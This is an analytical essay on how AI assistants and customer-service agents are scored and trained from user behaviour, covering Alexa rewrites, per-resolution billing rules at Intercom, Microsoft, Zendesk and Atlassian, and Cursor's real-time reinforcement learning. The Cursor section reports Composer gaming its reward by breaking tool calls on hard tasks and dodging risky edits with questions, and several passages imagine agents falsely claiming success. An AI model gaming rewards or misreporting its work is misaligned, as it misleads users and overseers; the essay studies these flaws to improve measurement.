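Amazon went further and used second attempts to change what its voice assistant did. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from customers who correct a misheard request. If Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and finds nothing, some customers give up, but others say "play imagine dragons" more clearly. Once enough people have done this, Alexa can make the substitution without asking.

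The system used three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers. It split them into sessions wherever a customer paused for more than 45 seconds and converted each request into a structured interpretation, such as "play music, album name: despicable me". It marked a session as a failure if the customer ended it by interrupting Alexa, for example with "stop", or left after Alexa said that it couldn't handle the request. Apart from some edge cases, it marked every other session as a success, defined as "the absence of failure".

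The sessions together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. Here each step leads from one interpretation to another or to one of the two endings. For an original request s and a possible replacement t, the system computes

Φ(t) = P(success | t) × Σₙ Pⁿ(t | s),

where Pⁿ(t | s) is the probability that a customer who started with s has reached t after n steps. The product is the probability that a session starting with s ends successfully at t. If some replacement scores higher than the original request does on its own, Alexa uses the best one. In a toy example, one way of asking for the *Despicable Me* album never leads directly to success, while another scores 2/3.

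Before launch, annotators checked 5,679 rewrites and found 93.4% of them accurate. In an A/B test of more than two weeks, rewriting cut the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%. Three months after the release, 11.8 rewrites significantly improved results for every one that significantly worsened them, close to the ratio of 12.0 implied by the annotators' labels. This is a good result for automatically generated labels. The agreement with human judgments matters because Amazon's routine monitoring relied on another model's predictions of which exchanges had gone wrong.

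The bad rewrites show where the labels fail. The system learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for *Carter Four*. According to the paper, such errors can arise when a request didn't work for a while and customers settled for something similar. A customer who accepts a substitute and goes quiet looks the same as one whose request Alexa finally understood. To catch these cases, Amazon compared each rewrite with the original request and blocked any rewrite that caused significantly more friction.

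The definition of success also has the flaw from the worked example. It counts an interaction as a success when the customer hears the wrong song and leaves without saying anything, but as a failure when the customer leaves after Alexa says it can't find an artist. This favors a rewrite that leads to some plausible song over one that leads Alexa to say it can't find a match.

Deployment caused another problem because the rewrites changed the data the system learned from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who asks for the song "Team" by Lorde, which Alexa transcribes as "play theme". The system learns to rewrite this correctly, and customers stop complaining. In later training data, "play theme" then ends in success, so the system treats it as needing no rewrite and drops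 the fix. The complaints return, the system relearns the rewrite, and the cycle repeats.

Recording every rewrite as a step in the session causes the opposite error. If Alexa wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the original request looks defective because of the failure, even though it worked before.

The 2022 system instead compares sessions in which Alexa rewrote a request with sessions in which it left the same request unchanged, and estimates the probability that rewriting helps. It gives a rewrite less influence if the customer follows it with a similar-sounding request. In offline tests, the system scored 27.45% higher than the earlier model on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the paper reports up to 31.22% fewer defects in relative terms.

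### From results pages to agents

Makers of agents can use much of this, and some already interpret the user's next message to a language-model assistant much as search companies interpreted the next query. Bing's decomposition applies almost unchanged. If developers send a coding agent more messages per month, its maker should find out whether they are bringing it more tasks or needing more attempts at each one. The Alexa experience is also a reason to keep some sessions free of any new intervention, for comparison.

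But the searcher could usually judge the results by looking at them. Someone who wanted maps of Louisiana and got maps of Los Angeles could see the mistake at once. A user may believe a wrong exchange rate on a results page, but the page didn't include a statement that the search had succeeded. An agent's completion message is such a statement, and it is what Williams and colleagues call an endogenous feature, because the agent controls it. The developer's silence is also partly endogenous, as in the worked example.

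The delay before users discover a failure also undermines sessions per user, Bing's preferred metric. A disappointed searcher often tries again within minutes, in the same session. The developer whose import fails at night comes back the next morning and starts a new session, so the failed repair raises the metric, at least until she switches to another product. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user but had no good way to identify them, so they used sessions instead, which is riskier for agents.

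## Customer service: when silence counts as a resolution

Some software companies that sell AI customer service agents charge for each conversation the agent resolves. What a business pays can therefore depend on whether a conversation counts as resolved when the customer simply stops replying. These companies have to publish what they count as resolved, so outsiders can check their rules case by case.

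Intercom, which makes customer service software, sells an agent called Fin. Fin uses a business's help articles to answer questions and can carry out procedures the business sets up, such as issuing a refund. The business pays $0.99 for each resolution.

### Fin's rule

Intercom defines two kinds of resolution on Fin's pricing page. A confirmed resolution means the customer replied to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". An assumed resolution means the customer left without asking for more help. Intercom counts an assumed resolution when the customer stays silent for 24 hours after an answer.

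Some conditions protect the business. Fin has to give an actual answer, so Intercom doesn't charge for a reply to "hello". It charges at most once per conversation, and not at all if the customer asks for a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation later for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period. This corresponds to a late penalty of L = 1 in the worked example.

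If a frustrated customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for further help, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and bills the $0.99. If Fin detects the customer's frustration and passes them to a human, the escalation is free. Intercom advises businesses worried about this to set up rules that make Fin hand over sooner. Two equally frustrated customers can still produce different bills if one types something and the other closes the window.

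If Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help, the conversation stays resolved and billable even when a human employee steps in because they think it needs attention.

Intercom now also charges a business $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a handoff to a human, a change announced in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). Handoffs under Fin's default behavior or general escalation rules are still free.

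### Why an answer and a question end differently

Suppose a customer writes that a shop charged her twice for the same shoes. Fin finds a help article about temporary card holds but can't tell whether it applies to her. It could do any of the following, and after each one she closes the window without another word:

- Fin tells her that the second charge is probably a temporary hold. After 24 hours this becomes an assumed resolution, and the shop pays $0.99.
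- Fin asks for her order number. The conversation closes after a period of inactivity with no resolution state, and the shop pays nothing, because Fin's last message was a question.
- Fin admits that it can't find an answer. Under the definitions in Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, the conversation is "unanswered", so there is no resolution to bill.
- Fin passes her to an employee under its default rules, and she leaves before anyone replies. This is an escalation, and the shop pays nothing.

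She may get no help in any of the four cases, but Intercom earns a fee only for the guess. The guess doesn't have to be correct, because Fin's reporting definitions describe an answer as "any content that could potentially answer the customer's question".

Intercom has a good reason not to bill when a customer leaves the agent's question unanswered. A question alone gives her nothing, and charging for her silence would reward pointless questions. But Intercom does bill when she goes silent after an answer, even though her behavior is identical. The two cases differ in the agent's last message, which is an endogenous feature in the sense of Williams and colleagues.

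The incentive to guess is limited, because asking a question costs Intercom money only when the customer leaves without answering. If she sends her order number, Fin can give a better answer and still earn the $0.99. Unanswered questions also appear to lower Fin's resolution rate, because Intercom divides resolutions by all the conversations in which Fin had a chance to resolve something. This is like scoring them as zero in the worked example, and it penalizes useful questions in the same way.

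Many real messages both give an answer and ask a question, such as "It's probably a temporary hold. Which order was it?" Intercom's definitions don't settle which part decides the label.

Intercom's dashboard also reports a deflection rate, which counts even more endings as favorable. It includes resolved conversations, customers who left before getting an answer, and customers who left after reacting negatively to the last answer. This is a reasonable estimate of how many people a business kept away from its human staff, but it would be plainly wrong as a measure of solved problems. Intercom keeps the two rates separate.

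### Three other ways to label the same silence

Businesses use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a session's outcome label depends on how the agent chooses its next step. Under "generative orchestration", the agent carries out plans. When a session times out, the outcome is "resolved implied" unless a plan is waiting for the user's input, in which case the session isn't resolved. This is close to Fin's distinction between answers and questions.

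The older "classic orchestration" uses topics, which are conversation branches that the builder defines. In this mode, a session counts as "resolved implied" only if the agent reached the End of Conversation topic and the user then let the session time out without confirming success. In either mode, an engaged session that times out after 30 minutes without being resolved or escalated counts as "abandoned".

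The two modes can therefore label the same silence differently. Suppose an employee asks a company's agent how many vacation days she has left, gets the wrong number and closes the window. The classic rule counts the session as abandoned unless the agent had reached its closing topic, while the generative rule counts it as "resolved implied" because the agent wasn't waiting for her to reply. A company that switches from classic to generative mode could see its resolution rate rise even if its agent helps no more people than before.

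Microsoft is more careful about escalations, which it divides by cause. If a bank requires a person to approve transfers above $25,000, the handoff is "system intended" and needs no investigation. A handoff after three failed attempts at a task is "system unintended" and usually means the user was stuck.

Zendesk, a competitor of Intercom, waits longer before counting silence as a resolution. Under a rule it introduced on May 18, 2026, a language model reads the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk charges the business for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions".

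Zendesk's earlier rule for messaging agents was weaker. It required the AI evaluation to confirm that the reply was relevant, but a relevant reply can still be wrong. For its more advanced messaging agents, Zendesk already checked whether the request was resolved, but by default it did so two hours after the customer's first message, before most customers would have discovered a bad answer.

Zendesk loosened its headline metric, the automated resolution rate, while making its billing stricter. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate used to count only verified resolutions and now also counts contained ones. In an invented example, a business has 1,000 conversations, of which 450 are verified, 150 contained, 300 escalated and 100 unassisted (only small talk or system replies). Its rate would be 45% under the old formula and 60% under the new one. Zendesk told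 its users that the rate might rise and is recalculating up to two years of past data using the new formula.

In *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, Zendesk criticizes others for a similar practice, counting chats that merely time out as resolved. In one example, a customer asks for help with a double charge, an automated reply promises to look into it, and the customer steps away. Under Zendesk's current terms, a conversation like this would probably fail the check and cost nothing, but it might still raise the automated resolution rate.

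Atlassian, which makes software for teams, defines a resolution in *About customer service agent resolutions*. The agent must give a complete answer without handing off to a human, and a language model must judge that the agent resolved the conversation. Conversations in which the agent says it can't help don't count. The definition doesn't mention silence. The agent is currently free, but Atlassian plans to charge per resolution.

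The table shows how each company's current rule would label the same four endings, assuming the customer never writes again and the agent gave no other substantive reply. The Microsoft entries use its generative rule. "Unclear" means the company's published definitions don't settle which label applies.

| Ending | Fin | Copilot Studio | Zendesk | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved, customer silent | Assumed resolution, billed | Resolved implied | Verified if the AI check passes, otherwise contained | Resolved if the judge agrees |
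| Wrong answer, customer silent | Assumed resolution, billed | Resolved implied | Contained if the check catches the error, otherwise verified and billed | Resolved unless the judge catches the error |
| Agent admits it can't help | Unanswered, not billed | Unclear; read literally, resolved implied if no plan is waiting | Unclear; depends on whether this is a system reply | Not a resolution |
| Agent asks a question, customer silent | No resolution state, not billed | Abandoned, if a plan is waiting for the reply | Unclear | Unclear, though a question alone isn't a complete answer |

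Fin and Copilot Studio give a wrong answer followed by silence the same label as a solved problem. Zendesk and Atlassian can distinguish the two only if the error shows in the text. A good judge might detect that "refunds take five to seven business days" doesn't tell a customer where her refund is, but it would need the payment records to detect that nobody issued the refund.

The check also depends on how well language models recognize failure. A judge that tends to approve, like the best model in the test by Hong and colleagues, would pass many bad conversations. Zendesk and Atlassian give no error rates with their definitions, and Zendesk also charges for the work it is judging.

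Waiting longer helps only with failures that customers discover before the wait ends. A customer told that her refund will take a week has no reason to complain within 30 minutes, 24 hours or 72 hours. Fin's deduction has no stated deadline, so it could still correct this case if she returns to the same conversation.

### How often the label is wrong

The public evidence comes mostly from a few businesses that read their own conversations. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), posted on Intercom's community forum in May, describes four weeks of tickets. Fin took part in 40 tickets and marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest found that it hadn't solved 9 of those 16.

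If 9 of the 16 were wrong, Fin's true resolution rate was 7 of 40, or 17.5%, compared with the 40% on the dashboard. The post miscalculates it as 12.5%. At $0.99 for each of the 16, the business would have paid about $2.26 for each problem Fin solved.

This is an anecdote from one dissatisfied business. Even if the 16 tickets were a random sample, the share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. The author also judged the tickets and did not report what the customers thought.

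bosbeest wanted Intercom to stop assuming success whenever an employee replied after Fin, since an employee would hardly write to a customer whose problem was solved. Intercom had told users at an event that month that such a reply would cancel the charge. Its representative answered that this had been a mistake. Intercom bills when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help, whether or not an employee steps in. The representative apologized and said the company was following such feedback as it considered changes to how it measures resolutions.

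Letting an employee's reply cancel the charge would add useful evidence, but a business could then avoid paying by having an employee send a pointless follow-up after every good answer. Because the business also has an interest in the label, it is hard to let either side decide alone.

A second business reported a similar problem but gave no figures. In *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, Wright (2026) described a wide gap between confirmed and assumed resolutions and said many of the assumed ones were unsolved, usually because the question was complex or personal. When Wright tried to have Fin pass inactive customers to a human, Fin stopped answering even basic questions and sent everything to the human team.

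By contrast, another user, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin several times and typically found only a handful of resolutions where the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given workable instructions that the customer didn't follow, or a correct answer that the customer didn't like. The user was responding to *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), which asked other businesses about conversations wrongly marked as resolved, as research for a possible auditing product.

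The two audits may have used different standards as well as different customers. A customer who ignores correct instructions still has the problem, so a business would count this as a failure if it wants to know how many problems went away, but not if it wants to know whether Fin answered well. "Resolved" can refer to either standard, and a customer's silence doesn't show whether either was met.

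Both audits could also miss people who come back another way. As evidueMaker points out, if a customer gives up on the chat and phones three days later, Intercom can't connect the call to the resolution. Fin's reports do include a recontact rate for customers who start a new Intercom conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution. But Intercom's published deduction applies only to the same conversation, so a new one doesn't remove the charge.

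The recontact rate can also understate how often customers return after a resolution, because Intercom divides by all new conversations, not just resolved ones. If 600 of 1,000 conversations end in a resolution and 30 of those customers soon start another conversation, the rate is about 3%, although 5% of the resolutions led to a new contact. Some of those customers will have a new question, so not every recontact is a failure.

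Another participant in the thread suggested a better test. A business exports its resolved conversations, matches them by customer with its email and phone records, and flags anyone who made contact again within 72 hours or seven days. It then has someone read a sample to separate old problems from new ones. If Fin can issue refunds or change subscriptions, the business also checks that those changes appear in its billing system, because a customer can leave happy after Fin promises a refund that never goes through.

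### Customers who leave a human queue

Customers also left silently when only people answered them. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2019) examines customers who contact a company by text and leave without any sign. Unlike a caller who hangs up, a customer who stops looking at a chat window still seems to be there, so the company can't be sure who has left the queue or how long people are willing to wait.

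*Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023) treats customers who abandon silently as a main source of uncertainty in measuring abandonment and patience. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) deals with how to identify these customers and limit the operational damage.

These customers often leave while still waiting for a human, before they have an answer to judge. Intercom therefore can't use the research to estimate what share of its assumed resolutions are wrong. But the research does show that people who give up on text-based service often say nothing, which weakens the idea that a dissatisfied customer would have complained.

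AI agents also send people into these queues. Microsoft ends the session and records an escalation when the agent starts a transfer, whether or not the conversation reaches an employee. A customer who then gives up in the queue gets the same label as one who was helped by an employee.

Companies with human agents need to know when a conversation is over, because each open chat takes up an employee's time. In *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026) try to predict when conversations have ended, using language models and statistical models of timing. They note that closing a conversation too early can make customers contact the company again, while closing it too late wastes staff capacity. An AI agent loses very little by keeping a chat open, so its maker could wait much longer before deciding whether to count the chat as resolved, although it would also have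 to bill for the chat later.

Crisis counseling uses the opposite default. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) analyzes conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free service where people in a mental health crisis text with counselors. It counts a conversation as unsuccessful if the person disengages before it reaches a close. Someone who wanted a store's opening hours has no reason to say goodbye, but a person in crisis who stops replying may need help urgently. The sensible default depends on why people usually leave and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

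### The case for counting silence

Intercom argues reasonably that in ordinary customer service, silence usually means success. Fergal Reid, its chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought (transcript dated February 2026) that people who get what they need from a support bot tend to leave without thanking it. He calls silent endings after an answer "soft resolutions" and explicit confirmations "hard resolutions", and estimates that there are about 30 to 40 hard resolutions for every 100 soft ones.

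If that ratio is right, a company that counted only confirmed resolutions would discard 71% to 77% of the total, including many real successes. Businesses would pay less but learn less about how well the agent works, and customers who like to say thank you would have far more influence than everyone else.

According to Reid, Fin also offers to connect the customer with a human if she didn't get what she needed. Silence after that offer is better evidence than silence alone, because she could have asked for a human with one short reply. The silence still isn't conclusive, since she may expect a long wait or believe a wrong answer.

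A customer's confirmation can also be wrong. "Ok thanks" can be a polite way to end a conversation that didn't solve the problem, and people often send it before they have tried the advice. Pressing customers for an explicit yes would produce more of these unreliable confirmations. Even bosbeest, who wanted a better rule, rejected a suggestion to steer customers into saying a particular thing, calling it error-prone and not the support team's job.

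Fin's rule is at least simple enough that both sides can check a bill. A business can see whether Fin answered and whether the customer wrote back, but it can't easily verify a language model's verdict. If about one assumed resolution in five is wrong and that share stays constant, the $0.99 price works out to roughly $1.24 per real success, and a business can decide whether that is worth paying.

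Training is different, because it can change the error rate, as in the worked example. It therefore matters what Intercom trains Fin on.

### What Fin learns from

According to Reid, Intercom built a "resolution model" that predicts from an answer whether it would have resolved the customer's question. Intercom uses this prediction in reinforcement learning in place of a signal from a real customer. The training also takes into account the answer's length and use of bullet points, and it uses other language models as judges.

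Reid said that Intercom does not use soft and hard resolutions directly for this kind of training, because the training takes place offline, with no live customers to react. Intercom trains a candidate version and then compares it with the current one in an A/B test. For Fin's retrieval model, which finds relevant help articles, it does rely heavily on training with feedback from users who said an answer had resolved their question.

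Reid doesn't specify which customer signals the resolution model learned to predict. If they included silent endings, the model could have learned to score answers that make people give up as successes. If they included only explicit confirmations, the model would avoid that problem but learn only from the minority of customers who reply. Either way, the data would include some customers who believed a wrong answer.

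In March 2026, about a month after that transcript, Intercom released Fin Apex 1.0, its own model for writing Fin's answers. VentureBeat reported that the company had trained it with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes". The training was meant to teach the model, among other things, to recognize when an issue is truly resolved and when a customer is still frustrated.

Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* credits the model's performance to the company's own evaluations and to billions of data points from customer service interactions, but doesn't name the reward used in training. None of these accounts identifies assumed resolutions as the reward. Reid's description makes it plausible that the reward was a learned prediction of resolution, but he gave it before the release and was talking about Intercom's training in general.

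Apex 1.0 had a resolution rate of 73.1% in Intercom's benchmarks, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, according to VentureBeat. Fin's published resolution rate combines confirmed and assumed resolutions. If the benchmark did the same, the two-point lead could come from more solved problems, more customers leaving without replying, or both.

### Soft and hard resolutions in A/B tests

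Intercom has a safeguard against that ambiguity. Reid says that when Intercom tests a new model, soft resolutions should rise, hard resolutions should not fall, and the ratio between the two should stay roughly constant. He says this is to avoid building a "deflection machine", which would get rid of customers without helping them.

An invented example shows which failures this would catch. Suppose the current version of Fin gets 600 soft and 210 hard resolutions per 1,000 conversations, and the remaining 190 customers ask for more help. One new version gives vague answers, so 60 of those 190 give up instead of asking for help. Another falsely tells 81 of the 190 that it has issued their refund, and they respond as satisfied customers would, with 60 leaving silently and 21 saying thanks.

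| Per 1,000 conversations | Current version | More customers give up | More customers believe a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft resolutions | 600 | 660 | 660 |
| Hard resolutions | 210 | 210 | 231 |
| Customer asks for more help | 190 | 130 | 109 |
| Hard as a share of soft | 35% | 32% | 35% |

Neither new version solves more problems. The vague one passes the first test because hard resolutions don't fall, but its lower ratio should raise suspicion. The dishonest one passes both tests and looks like a clear improvement. Intercom's safeguard can therefore catch answers that make customers give up, but not answers that convincingly mislead them.

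Intercom's A/B tests have also shown that resolutions can rise for reasons unrelated to an answer's content. Reid reports that slower responses almost always lead to more resolutions, including hard ones, and suggests that the delay may make customers think the bot has done more work. A longer answer can then appear better in a test simply because it took longer to arrive. Intercom found the effect because it tests on millions of interactions. Reid still considers faster responses better for customers.

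For Apex 2.0, the next version, Intercom instead emphasizes confirmed resolutions. On Fin's model page, it claims 8.6% more of them than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (statements the model makes up). It also advertises that the model asks for clarification instead of guessing and escalates honestly when it can't answer. Intercom usually earns nothing when a customer leaves after a clarifying question or an escalation, so it evidently doesn't design Fin solely to collect fees for silent endings.

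These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the page doesn't explain how the company measured them. Counting confirmed resolutions at least excludes customers who gave up silently. The hallucination figure is more useful where customers believed a wrong answer, because it doesn't depend on how they reacted.

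## Cursor's Composer: training on what developers do next

A coding agent's work stays in the developer's files after she stops replying, so the agent's maker can check later whether she kept it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses this kind of evidence to compare versions of the agent and to train Composer, its own coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the training works. SpaceX bought Cursor in August. It renamed the product Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

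### An earlier version for autocomplete

Cursor first trained on live behavior with Tab, an autocomplete feature that predicts a developer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the reward with a simple example in which Tab gets 0.75 for a suggestion the developer accepts, −0.25 for one the developer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

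The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming Tab had the same number of chances to make suggestions, developers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. But developers accept a suggestion before running the code, so acceptance doesn't show that the code works.

### The five-hour cycle

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a developer's computer is much easier to simulate than the developer, and that using a model to simulate the developer would introduce errors. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks that raise its reward in the simulation.

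Real-time RL (reinforcement learning) uses real sessions instead, in a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, to developers.
2. The editor logs how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions.
3. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
4. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
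5. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to check for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day. The test suites include CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. These suites should catch a version that has become worse at programming, but a version that falsely claims more often that it has finished a task could still pass if its code is no worse. Naman Jain (2026) writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that CursorBench also measures how the agent interacts with users, but he reports only the results for correctness.

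### Fresh data and large batches

Cursor hurries because this kind of training needs data from the current model. The Tab post explains the reason with the policy gradient, a formula for how the average reward J changes when the model's weights θ change:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

Here, s is the situation (such as the state of the codebase), a is what the model did, R is the reward, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model does a in situation s. For each action in the log, the training system computes the change to the weights that would make that action more likely. It then moves the weights in that direction if the reward was good and in the opposite direction if it was bad.

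The average E covers actions that the current model takes. Each update slightly changes the model's behavior, so the old log records what a previous version did. Suppose the log shows that shorter explanations get higher rewards. Repeated updates from the same log would keep shortening them, even after developers had started to complain that they couldn't follow the agent's work. Jackson and colleagues warn more generally that older data makes training more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

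They also say the method needs large batches because the signal is noisy. Developers differ in temperament and tasks differ in difficulty, so the same behavior may draw a complaint one day and none the next. If 70% of sessions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points over 1,000 sessions and about 0.05 points over a million.

Large batches reduce only random error. If developers regularly overlook a certain kind of mistake, a million sessions will give a precise measure of their approval but little evidence of whether the code works.

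### What the A/B tests of Composer 1.5 measured

Cursor tested improvements to Composer 1.5 behind Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the developer. Jackson and colleagues report three changes:

| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

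Cursor doesn't give base rates or sample sizes, or say whether the percentages are relative. If they are relative, and 10% of sessions previously drew a dissatisfied follow-up, the new rate would be 9.7%, or three fewer per thousand sessions.

The post also reports no check of whether the code worked. Developers may have kept more of Composer's edits and complained less because it solved more tasks or, as in the worked example, because they believed more false reports. Nothing in the post suggests the second explanation, but these two metrics can't rule it out.

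An agent could also raise the persistence figure by attempting less. In an invented example, an agent edits code in 1,000 tasks and 800 of the edits persist. A new version asks a question instead of editing in the 100 riskiest tasks, where 40 of the edits would have persisted. Now 760 of 900 edits persist, so the rate rises from 80% to 84% even though the agent completes less work.

The change in latency makes the other two figures harder to interpret, because speed alone can change how users react, as it did in Intercom's tests. Composer's faster responses may have made developers complain more or less often.

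### Broken tool calls

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to exploit the reward. In one, Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call (a tool call is a structured request an agent uses to read a file or run a command). Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

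Suppose a good result scores 1 and a bad one scores −1. On a task that Composer has a 30% chance of solving, a real attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a session that Cursor discards incurs no penalty.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how a model can learn from sessions that never enter its training data, but the policy gradient may explain it. On hard tasks, most valid attempts earn a negative reward, which makes them less likely. Since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, other actions become more likely, including broken calls. On easy tasks, valid attempts earn positive rewards and become more likely, which makes broken calls less likely. The model can therefore end up breaking its calls selectively on the tasks it tends to fail, without any plan to deceive.

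Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples, which is safe because an invalid tool call is almost never right.

Routine monitoring could also help catch such behavior. Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when a tool's error rate rises well above normal for a given model. Cursor sorts these errors by cause, so a rise in invalid arguments appears separately from a rise in users stopping the agent. It is unclear from the posts whether such an alert exposed the broken calls.

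### Questions instead of risky edits

The other case was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor couldn't treat every question as a failure, because a good agent asks when a request is ambiguous.

Tab's reward is also 0 when the model does nothing, but the incentive to do nothing reverses once a suggestion has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in Composer's reward function, this incentive never reversed, and that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply without intervention.

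They don't describe the quirk. A reward averaged over the edits the agent chooses to make, for example, would have this effect. Imagine ten tasks in which the chance that an edit persists is 95%, 85%, 75% and so on down to 5%. If the agent edits in all ten, the average is 50%. If it asks a question instead of editing on the worst task, the average rises to 55%. Skipping the next-worst raises it to 60%, and the average keeps rising until the agent edits only in the easiest task. Under Tab's simple reward, the agent would gain by skipping only the 5% and 15% tasks.

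Cursor noticed the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward function so that the rate stabilized. The post doesn't give the new formula. A stable rate shows that Composer had stopped editing less and less, but it could still be asking too many questions or too few.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests that could help tell these apart. An intent evaluation checks how the model handles ambiguous requests, and an eager-editing evaluation checks whether it leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question. An agent that always asks or always edits should do badly on at least one.

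### Outcomes without a label

In both cases, Composer could avoid a bad score by ending a session in a way that the reward did not cover. The agent in the worked example could do the same when the company dropped sessions with unanswered questions.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* discusses a similar choice in simulated training. Some language model developers discard attempts that exceed the maximum length, so that the model isn't penalized for running out of room. The report cites earlier work in which this made outputs grow too quickly, as one would expect if the model had learned to avoid bad scores by running too long. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding such attempts and decided to keep them.

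So a company has to decide what reward to give every kind of ending, including seemingly uninformative ones. Zero can be reasonable, as with Tab, if the designers have worked out when training will favor it over the alternatives. Composer's most common uninformative ending is probably a developer closing the editor without replying, and Jackson and colleagues don't say what reward that gets. If Cursor counts it as a success, the reward has the flaw from the worked example. If Cursor discards it, training can favor responses that nobody answers.

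### Keep rate and the next message

In a later post, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor judges quality when it tests changes to its agent harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. One measure is the keep rate, the share of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed periods. A low keep rate suggests the user had to correct the code by hand or ask the agent to redo it.

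For the other measure, a language model reads the user's reply to the agent's initial output and judges whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz call moving on to the next feature a strong sign of success. They consider a pasted stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) a reliable sign of failure.

For the developer with the broken supplier import, the two measures would work as follows:

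| What happened | Keep rate | Her next message |
|---|---|---|
| Solved: the import works | High | Success if she starts another task; nothing to read if she leaves |
| Gave up: the dates weren't the problem, so she fixes the import herself | Low if she removes the agent's change, high if she leaves it in place | Nothing to read if she leaves |
| Misled: she believes the import works | High until she discovers the failure and replaces the code | Success if she starts another task |

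The keep rate's main advantage is that it can detect some users who gave up on the agent without saying so. If a developer deletes the agent's date-parsing code and writes her own, the keep rate falls even if she never complains. But she might instead find the real cause of the bug in another file and leave the agent's useless change in place because it does no harm, in which case the keep rate would miss the failure.

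Neither measure helps much when a user has been misled, because she keeps the bad code and confidently asks for the next feature, and both measures count this as a success. Their agreement adds little evidence that the agent succeeded, since both depend on whether she has noticed the problem.

#### Wrong code that stays and useful code that goes

Suppose the agent gets the import to run by skipping every row whose date it can't read. The job finishes without an error each night, but 2% of the supplier's products keep their old prices. The developer may not find out for months, and the keep rate would stay at 100% the whole time.

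Even when she notices, the keep rate may barely fall. If the agent wrote 40 lines and she corrects the two that caused the failure, 95% of the lines remain. The failed import then scores higher than a working one she later tidies by rewriting half of it.

Useful code can also be deleted. She might ask the agent for a short script that finds which supplier file breaks the import, run it once and delete it. The script has a keep rate of zero even though it did everything she wanted. A prototype that convinces a team to choose a different design is also useful, even though its code is discarded.

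Longer observation periods catch more delayed failures, but they also give the developer more time to change good code for unrelated reasons. Heule and Katz don't say which intervals Cursor uses.

#### Moving on and coming back with an error

A message about the next feature suggests that the last one no longer needs attention. Such a message is better evidence than silence because many developers test a change before they continue. Others ask for several features in a row and test them together at the end, so their early messages are weak evidence. A developer may also write, "Leave the import, let's do the export page". A good language model should recognize this as giving up, but a simple rule that counts new topics as success would misclassify it.

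A pasted stack trace is stronger evidence because it shows that she ran something and it crashed. But the crash may not be the agent's fault. The agent may have fixed the date problem, and the import now runs further and crashes on a missing database permission that nobody knew about.

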